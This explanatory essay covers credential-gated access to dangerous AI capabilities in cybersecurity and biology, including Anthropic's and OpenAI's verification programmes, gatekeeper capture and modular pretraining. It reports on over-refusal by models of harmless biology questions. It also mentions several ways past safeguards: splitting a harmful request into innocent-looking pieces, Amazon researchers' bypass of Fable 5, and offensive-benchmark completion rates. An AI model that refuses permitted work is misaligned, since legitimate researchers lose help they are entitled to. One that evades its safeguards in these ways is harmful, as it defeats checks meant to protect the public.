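# Credential-gated access to dangerous AI capabilities and the record of gatekeeping abuse

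## What a credential gate is and how it can be abused

A credential gate is a rule that unlocks a capability only for people or organisations that have proved who they are, what they are qualified to do, or both. Since early 2026, leading AI companies have run such gates for cybersecurity work, and biosecurity specialists have proposed similar ones for biology. Vetted customers get a model that answers some of the requests the public model declines. Older gates of the same kind control who may practise medicine or read secret documents, and for a long period of American history one controlled who could vote. Some of these gates kept out the unfit, but some kept out competitors, Black citizens and dissenters, often under rules that looked reasonable as written.

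### Why the words of a request do not settle the matter

A vaccine developer needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, to choose what the vaccine should teach the immune system to attack. Someone who wants a virus to evade existing immunity needs the same information to choose which features to alter. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) opens with a question of this kind and places it in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code may likewise come from someone who plans to patch them or someone who plans to break in.

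Asking the user to explain a request is of limited help, since an attacker can easily make up an explanation. An attacker can also break one plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary ones that each look like coursework. In biology, the answer would be hard to judge even if the request were perfectly understood. Screening tools compare a designed sequence with known pathogens, so they miss designs that don't resemble anything known, and no current method reliably predicts whether a new protein will be toxic. For this reason, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that the companies hosting these tools examine the user as well as the output.

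Abilities like these, which can be used to protect or to harm, are called dual-use capabilities. Developers usually restrict them with a safeguard classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it assigns to a restricted category. A classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also block harmless requests, an error engineers call over-refusal. A credential gate lets the developer loosen the classifier only for some users, as OpenAI does for security professionals it approves. A gate often has several access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and list of unlocked activities.

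Entry commonly begins with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity and business before service. The practice comes from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify customers, turn away anyone under sanctions and then monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. Feldman and colleagues stress that identity checks and monitoring depend on each other. Without monitoring, a bank will miss slow misuse, and without identity checks it cannot tell who was responsible.

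### From structured access to the programmes of 2026

The idea predates the models that made it urgent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sketched "central access licensing", under which users would reach a capability through remote data centres, on stated terms, while the code stayed private. It also listed, as an open question, who might object to such a system and on what grounds. OpenAI did something similar in 2020. It had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its language model GPT-2, but it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an online interface. *Structured access* (2022) named the approach and described it in general terms: the developer allows controlled, arm's-length use, restricts what users can do, and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The emphasis at that stage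 was on limiting what any user could do, and sorting users by who they are became prominent later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, listed restriction to vetted groups and uses among the safeguards for dangerous models, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) urged developers to give cyber defenders a deliberate advantage. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026 and in April set out to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting models and towards verifying people. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started that same month with a small group of organisations, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*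 (2026), and by October it had a verification programme with three tiers.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital wants a model to confirm that a flaw in the hospital's software is exploitable. The first barrier is the lock, meaning the list of withheld capabilities and the mechanisms that withhold them. To get past it, she must meet the admission test, the standard that applies to every applicant. The gatekeeper, who applies that standard, may be a company, a professional board, an official or a government. The role can also be split. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a university vouches for its own researchers, and the company hosting the model decides which universities to trust.

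The gatekeeper then vets the analyst herself, checking her documents, her record and, in some systems, her associates. If she is refused, the rules on refusal and appeal determine whether she learns the reason and whether anyone other than the first decider reviews her case. If she is approved, the gatekeeper supervises her by logging her use and reviewing anything suspicious, and can suspend or expel her. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has nearly all of these features, though the remedy it offers a refused applicant is to apply again after seven days.

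A credential gate can work well in one part and fail in another. A fair test does little good if the person applying it decides arbitrarily, and an overly broad restriction forces people to apply for access that should never have required permission. Much depends on discretion, the room a gatekeeper has to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) treats discretion as a hazard and promises objective criteria, applied increasingly by automated means. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, tended to favour discretion. Several wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human to weigh the information instead of leaving it to automated checks, so that legitimate researchers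 with unusual backgrounds would not be excluded. Both concerns are well founded, because discretion lets gatekeepers admit legitimate applicants whom the rules overlooked but also lets prejudice influence their decisions.

### What a gate can test

Gatekeepers can test for identity, affiliation, competence or intent, which are easy to confuse because one application form often covers all four.

Identity is the cheapest thing to verify. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a commercial check at under two dollars per user. An identity check lets the gatekeeper refuse people on sanctions lists and trace misuse to a name, which may deter some people, but it doesn't show what a user plans to do.

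A gatekeeper that tests for affiliation relies on the judgement of an employer or university, which has already hired the applicant, supervises the work and has its own reputation at stake. This disadvantages people without such an affiliation. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

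Certificates, publications and accreditations are evidence of competence, but not of good intent. Checking competence is still useful where a clumsy user could cause an accident, and a professional with a career to lose may have more reason to behave. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, when they worked with Angelo Martino to attack and extort victims using BlackCat ransomware. CyberScoop reported that Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison for the 2023 attacks. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, according to the Justice Department. Both men would have easily passed a check of their skills or employment. Their case doesn't establish how common such betrayals are, but it shows that expertise does not guarantee good faith.

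Whether a competence test helps against malice depends on the field. In cybersecurity, it can admit the people best able to do damage with a powerful tool. In biology, much of the fear is that a model might lead novices through steps they could never manage alone, and a competence test does exclude novices, the group that would gain most from misuse.

Gatekeepers need to judge a user's intent, but no document proves it, so they usually ask for a stated purpose and some way of checking it. For the riskiest biological tools, Carter and Butchello would require a specific project, backed by funding papers or by a colleague who knows the plans. Feldman and colleagues would keep checking after admission. If a user generated sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue if the user had declared research on influenza vaccines, but would look more closely if the user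 had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. This monitoring provides better evidence than a certificate because it concerns conduct, but it still fails against a patient attacker whose cover story fits the work.

### Capture and its four forms

Capture is the use of a gate for a purpose other than its stated one. A gatekeeper may use the gate against rivals, as when North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. It may exclude a disfavoured group, as registrars in the American South did when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the voter rolls. It may target political opponents, as when the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after his resistance to the hydrogen bomb had made him powerful enemies. It may also sell access, as Illinois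 state employees did in the 1990s when they took bribes to give truck-driving licences to unqualified drivers.

Each of these gates had a defensible purpose, which helped hide its abuse. That makes capture hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Even an honest gatekeeper will make wrongful refusals, turning away applicants who would have used the capability legitimately, and wrongful admissions, letting in people who go on to misuse it. A reviewer who has never heard of a small university and keeps asking it for more paperwork may be prejudiced or merely ignorant, and the refused applicant can't tell which from the letter.

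AI companies have at least one clear conflict of interest in controlling access. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their own security products, Codex Security and Claude Security, and also decide which other security firms may use their strongest models and on what terms. The conflict exists whether or not either company acts on it. Control over access can also discourage criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker to describe how people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to losing access. They can feel this pressure even if the company never denies anyone access.

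### The case for gates and the case against

The case for gates is that the alternatives, refusing everyone and serving everyone, are worse. Refusing everyone denies defenders the capability while attackers turn to openly available models a little behind the best, steal the best ones, or, if they are states, build their own. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting exposure an "offensive overhang". Where the harm is irreversible, serving everyone is worse than refusing everyone. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gave the example of a system able to teach non-experts to make a virus that could cause a pandemic. A gate can improve on both alternatives without being perfect. OpenAI acknowledges on *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its cyber programme, that identity and professional-use checks will not prevent all misuse, and presents them as one layer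 among several.

Wybitul also argues that no legitimate user is worse off if the developer demands verification only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, because anyone unwilling to verify would have been refused anyway. The overall burden might also be light. Wybitul estimates that even a crude gate on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But people who work on pathogens presumably ask many of those questions, so they would meet the gate repeatedly.

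Critics of credential gates object to the power they give whoever controls access. As these models become ordinary equipment, that gatekeeper influences who can work in a field, what students can learn and which hospitals can find their own security flaws before criminals do. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes seriously the open-access argument that restriction concentrates power and may slow the discovery of countermeasures. The power is also concentrated in a few countries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that most closed models come from American companies or from Chinese companies under government control, so people in Europe and the Global South must apply to foreign companies for access. OpenAI has written that it does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves",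 but its access tiers partly decide this, and the company remains responsible for the decision even when it automates the criteria. Governments can also take control of access. By July 2026, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Exclusion can also spread from one gate to the next. Feldman and colleagues want the companies that host biological tools to share lists of people and institutions they have expelled, so that an offender cannot move to another provider. They accept that an institution that lost the trust of the major platforms would effectively lose access to biological AI. They regard this as a deterrent, and write that access "is a privilege, not a right". But if one company expelled a researcher by mistake, the shared list would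 shut that researcher out of the field's tools. Verification also creates a surveillance risk for approved users, which Wybitul acknowledges, because it ties a real name to every question they ask. Finally, a gate restricts only outside users. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models, where the gatekeeper is the user.

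Much of this disagreement depends on what the gate replaces. Wybitul's argument that nobody loses holds only where the model would have refused anyway. When a developer puts a formerly open capability behind the gate, every legitimate user takes on a burden, as Wybitul grants, and some will not be able to meet it. The developer also decides what the model refuses to the public, so by refusing more, it can make admitting the same users look more generous.

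## Deciding which capabilities to lock and building the lock

### Sorting a field by risk

Most questions about computer security or biology are harmless, so a developer that locks a whole field mainly obstructs people it has no reason to fear. The usual remedy is to divide the field by risk. For Claude Fable 5, the model it opened to the public in June 2026, Anthropic divided cybersecurity into four categories:

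| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from classifier errors |

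Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points, and an exploit is a program that uses a flaw. Security professionals do this work every day. Only authorisation separates it from crime, so a credential gate is most useful here. Anthropic wrote that it expected to block high-risk work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Anthropic concedes that defenders also regularly practise some activities in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software, but it blocks them because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

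*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides biology topics into three sets. The narrowest covers topics such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. The paper proposes that models refuse these topics to all general users and that the material also be kept out of training data. The middle set covers research with real scientific value and notable potential for misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified researchers would have access to this set. The third set is questions a model should always answer, including those about basic or widely known facts on alarming subjects.

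How tightly to restrict a capability also depends on who would gain from it. Differential access is the strategy of shaping access so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer following it would promote low-risk capabilities, especially those that free models already match, and might pay defenders to adopt them. It would vet users for riskier capabilities and favour defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. For capabilities close to those of a state's hackers, it would deny access by default and admit only a few organisations. Others could still benefit without a credential if the developer or a government ran the model for them, for example to test a hospital's defences.

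A capability poses less risk as equivalents become more widely available. Anthropic therefore aimed to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding on Fable 5, meaning finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September 2026 lets the public search for software vulnerabilities but still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit generation to weaker models.

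### Harmless pieces that add up

Classifying requests one at a time does not stop someone from assembling a dangerous answer out of ordinary ones. Wybitul proposes classifying the components of a dangerous activity instead of the activity as a whole. Knowledge about handling a dangerous pathogen, for example, might be divided into procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of specialised equipment. Experts would then rate each component by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since its schedules list chemical weapons and their precursors.

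This works only if at least one necessary component has few innocent uses. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of concepts that harmless work also needs. The developer must then either lock ordinary science or leave all the pieces open, though it can also look for patterns across requests. That is one reason Anthropic decided to keep 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and its other models of that class. But doing so means storing the conversations of many people who have done nothing suspicious.

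### Fields with a lock but no gate

Some restricted subjects have no process for granting access to verified users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the subjects that make the system pass a request to a weaker Claude model: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one (distillation), and a narrow set of tasks in developing leading AI models. Only cybersecurity and the life sciences have verification programmes.

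Chemistry is behind the same lock as biology, and Anthropic originally planned to lift both sets of safeguards together for selected life scientists. An industrial chemist with no connection to medicine or biology would presumably be a poor fit for that programme. Nuclear topics are not on the list. Fable's training and Anthropic's usage rules still limit which nuclear questions it answers, but the help page lists no programme that a nuclear engineer could apply to.

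The oddest lock covers AI research, including the infrastructure for training a model across many machines and the design of specialised chips, and at first users could not see it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered such requests, but that hidden measures made its help less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. A hidden lock can't have a gate, because users can't ask for an exemption from a restriction they don't know about. Even with the lock visible, the help page lists no way for an outside researcher to have it lifted. Anthropic also competes with some of the people the lock affects, so there is more reason than in biology to want someone else to check what it covers.

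### Wybitul's framework for matching content to credentials

In Wybitul's framework, the developer works with experts in advance to define content categories by subject and risk and to set a verification requirement for each. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification.

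The other steps take place while the model is producing an answer. The system classifies the output and, if it belongs to a restricted category, checks whether the user holds the right credential. If the user lacks it and the classifier's confidence is high, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the user lacks it but the classification is borderline, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange in more detail and hold the answer for a safety review. Repeated violations can lead to tighter restrictions.

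The estimate that a gate on all pathogen questions would touch 0.85% of queries comes from a deliberately crude version of this system. Wybitul took a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations, grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose names contained word stems such as "virus", "microb" and "infect". A similar count for all of biology came to 2.98%. The stems for the pathogen count also included "cell" and "neuro", so it probably includes a good deal of unrelated biology. But the conversations came only from the free and Pro tiers of Claude's consumer service, which leaves out companies and laboratories with business accounts, where many of the professional biologists are likely to be. The figure is therefore a fair guide to the burden on the general public, but not to the burden on scientists.

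Wybitul lists other limits. Classifiers will sometimes make mistakes, and some certifications are hard to obtain or don't exist in every country. Wybitul suggests manual approval as a stopgap for researchers in those places. The framework was also only a proposal when it appeared in 2025, and nobody had validated its suggested methods for classifying content by risk.

### Filters, separate models and removable parts

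Anthropic builds its locks from classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to SC Media. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. Anthropic can remove the classifiers for one field at a time. Its first Mythos 5 partners worked without the cybersecurity safeguards, while for biologists it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones.

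A developer can revise a classifier quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define restricted biology, took advice from experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier within about two months of the model's release. But the capability remains in the model, so the protection depends entirely on the classifier. Wybitul notes that the classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, because a large one would slow every answer.

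The developer can instead tune a second version of the model to refuse less and offer it only to approved users. Fewer of their requests are then blocked by mistake, but the developer must train, test and run a separate version for each access tier. This tuning changes only which requests the models refuse. If the developer wants the public model to lack the dangerous knowledge, it must train separate models on different data. Wybitul considers this robust against attack, because the public model never contains the knowledge, but impractical, because a company might have to maintain dozens of models.

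Wybitul also sketched a compromise in which a single model keeps its sensitive knowledge in separate compartments. This was entirely theoretical in 2025, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues have since built small models on a similar principle (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model of the usual kind is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds smaller blocks beside it, the auxiliary modules, one for each capability that the developer may want to withhold. With N modules, counting the core, the layer's output is

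$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h_in is the layer's input, E_i is the computation that module i performs on it, and m_i is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). Module 1 is the core, which is always on. To serve a vaccine laboratory, the developer would turn on the virology module and leave the cybersecurity module off.

Turning a module off achieves little unless the knowledge is inside it, and ordinary training spreads knowledge throughout the network. As a model practices predicting text, the training program calculates gradients, which are the changes to each weight that would reduce the error. GRAM uses labels on the text to control which weights receive these gradients. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parts learn from it only with a fixed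 probability, one half in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology in the core. On a batch of general text, the core always learns. In one of every five general batches, a randomly chosen module also ran and learned, to make the core's performance less sensitive to which modules are on.

The team needed a measure of how much capability remained after they turned a module off. Their reference point was a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text. They recorded its loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, and fitted a curve L to the loss on each subject over the course of training. The inverse of the curve, L⁻¹, turns any loss back into the training step at which the baseline reached it. For a model M and a subject D, with ℓ standing for the final loss, the compute ratio is

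$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}}, D)\big)}$$

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. Its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer keeps and 0 for everything it removes. By this measure, a model that scores 0.6 on a removed subject retains substantial knowledge of it, though some of the score reflects general language ability.

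### What the GRAM experiments found

The main test used models with 800 million parameters, or weights, which is tiny by current standards. The general training text was 16 billion tokens (word fragments) of educational web pages, scientific papers and code. Four subjects had their own modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each subject contributed about 40 million tokens.

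Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permissions and leaves out the unwanted text. GRAM's results were close to filtering's on both the kept and the removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. The team then trained each model further on a small sample of the removed material to see whether the capability would return. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a method that tries to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect. The team notes that even filtered models should recover some capability given much more material or computing power.

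GRAM's closest competitor was LoRA, a technique that trains small add-ons for a finished model without changing the model itself. The two performed about equally when only one add-on or module was active. With several active at once, LoRA generally got worse and GRAM did not. A gate would need such combinations because some users will qualify in two fields, and four modules allow sixteen combinations. GRAM also did much better when labels were missing. With half the training text unlabelled, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. No developer is likely to label a whole training set correctly, so this result may matter more in practice than the near-tie under perfect labelling.

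The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the removed capabilities fell further behind the baseline as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models gain mostly general language skills from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. The trend is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker for the largest models because the two largest sizes had only one run each and the virology score at 5 billion parameters was anomalous.

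The team has not tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models or in a working product. It also does not know how the separation is affected by post-training, when developers teach a raw model to follow instructions. The experiments measured text prediction rather than success at dangerous tasks. If a withheld capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no way to separate them. The labels that define a module must exist before training starts, so a developer that drew the boundary around virology badly might have to wait for its next model to correct it. A classifier would probably still have to handle the finer distinctions.

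### How much legitimate work the locks block

Marshall and colleagues tested models for both kinds of error in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, 398 in two risky sets and 144 harmless ones that any model should answer. The team put each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, and counted a response as a refusal if it withheld the substance of the request. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused the risky prompts most reliably were all Claude versions, and they also answered the fewest harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

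Ten of the 24 harmless themes were deliberately chosen to border on dangerous ones, in areas such as virology and biosafety, and the mistaken refusals clustered there. A biologist using that model therefore wouldn't necessarily lose a quarter of her work. A student of plant genetics would rarely notice the refusals, though a virologist would. Claude models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

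A model can refuse more risky prompts with little effect on how it handles harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky prompts when the team first tested it and 73.5% in early July, with almost no change in its answers to harmless prompts. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive by 15 and 12 percentage points. A single measurement of a lock can therefore be out of date within weeks.

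*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents another language model, gives newer and better scores on harmless prompts, but they are little help in judging whether the strictest locks have become more precise. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, and the 12 models compared with it answered between 97.7% and 100%. Beam's score for refusing risky prompts was only 64.6%, yet it ranked second, so most of that group had looser locks than the Claude models at the top of the earlier test.

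Fixed prompts also can't measure how often a lock blocks people in ordinary use. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users with biology queries were blocked far more often, because the company had intentionally blocked almost all such queries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

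Anthropic has since reduced the burden. The August revision cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. In September the company announced that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 allows vulnerability searches that Fable 5 often blocked. Without the starting rates, neither figure shows how much legitimate work the locks still stop. But they still stop most of the work of professional biologists. Anthropic advises against using Fable for biology research and drug development on its help page, and it sends such work to its weaker models unless the user gets in through a verification programme.

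### How long a lock is worth having

A lock keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere, most obviously from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the benchmark's developer, SecureBio, puts these models about four months behind closed ones in general capability. The lag in hacking or dangerous biology may be shorter or longer.

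Open-weight models also refuse less. The strictest one that Marshall and colleagues tested declined 47.1% of the risky prompts, and the most permissive model in their panel answered 379 of the 398. SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The benchmark can't support a conclusion that strong, because it records whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone in a laboratory. A lock can still restrict access to whatever only the newest models do well. GRAM might help with the rest, but only if developers of open-weight models chose to use it to remove the dangerous modules before publishing the weights.

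A lock on a capability therefore gives defenders a few months, and its value depends on how they use them. In cybersecurity they can gain lasting protection, because a flaw they repair now can't be used later against anyone who has installed the fix. In biology, vaccines and detection systems usually take longer than four months to develop, so a lock mostly postpones the danger, which may still be worthwhile when the danger is a pandemic. In both fields, vetting has to be quick. If vetting a hospital's security team takes three months and the lag is four, the team gets a one-month head start.

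The short lag is also a reason to give each locked capability a review date. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. In June 2026, Anthropic established that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

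## Admitting security professionals: the programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's public models block much of the work that penetration testers do, so the company needs a way to distinguish testers from malicious hackers. OpenAI has the same problem. Anthropic gave its strongest model to a few dozen organisations that maintain critical software, while OpenAI started with an identity check for individuals and kept its most permissive models for invited users. By the autumn of 2026 both companies had adopted tiered access, and applicants had to prove more the closer their work came to attacking systems.

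### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) names those three companies among the participants. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) also lists Nvidia and Google, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency joined later.

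Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the 150 organisations it added in June. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members supply software that other organisations rely on. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

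This is differential access to a scarce and dangerous tool, and it excludes independent researchers, however skilled. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities, but Glasswing had about 200 members. Even members needed more than Anthropic's approval. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) describes select organisations regaining access in June only with the US government's consent.

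Other professionals could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which Anthropic launched in mid-April. It was free and had a single level of access, but it covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one customer published, Anthropic promised to stop blocking dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences) and bug bounty hunting (finding flaws for rewards). A team with several accounts had to apply for each one. Decisions could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its researcher was blocked one morning and approved the same afternoon.

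In August Anthropic tried giving customers the results of Mythos without access to the model. Its Claude Security product began using Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never prompts Mythos, so nobody can prompt it to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle. On 6 October, it merged Glasswing and the old CVP into one programme with three tiers.

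### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as a way for teams to apply for the access that suits their work. All three tiers include Mythos. The table follows Anthropic's published rules for applicants. It mentions API keys, which are passwords that let programs use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
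|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
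| Evidence | Identity or business details and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a professional security practice | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls the organisation must attest to | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Stronger login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
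| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an accreditation such as CREST, a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), or authority to assign CVE numbers. A company's own red team needs proof of a wider security programme, details of the team, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also supply staff certificates such as OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), public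 examples of its work, or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee admission.

For anyone who wants to attack systems, the important boundary is between the first two tiers, Defense Access and Red Team Access. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage offensive operations. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did without safeguards.

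Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval covers only the member's own systems and independent bug bounty work, so a firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again.

Anthropic may reject an organisation even if it is technically qualified. In its October guidance, the company says it considers whether an applicant's main business is defence, whether local law could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case it is more cautious. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), by contrast, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among the existing users of the company's programme. Anthropic's applicants can see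 what might count against them, but Anthropic doesn't say how much weight it gives each factor.

Neither of Anthropic's two help pages on the programme describes an appeal. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and meanwhile keeps any lower tier it qualified for. Anthropic does not promise to give a reason or to assign a different reviewer to the second application. Reapplying is therefore much more useful to someone who forgot a document than to someone whose reviewer misjudged the case.

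Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition limits the grounds for expulsion, but Anthropic alone decides whether a member has violated the policies. Its October guidance set no such condition on its right to review, narrow or withdraw a grant.

### Data retention as the price of admission

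Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use and let people review whatever its automated monitors flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. The monitoring serves the same purpose as the continued checks Feldman and colleagues propose for biology, since an attacker who gains access by posing as a researcher must still avoid suspicion while using the model.

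The records are sensitive, though. A tester's prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network. These details would be valuable to a thief, and the client may have forbidden the tester to share them. A researcher who used Claude to look for flaws in Anthropic's own products would reveal her findings to the company as she worked.

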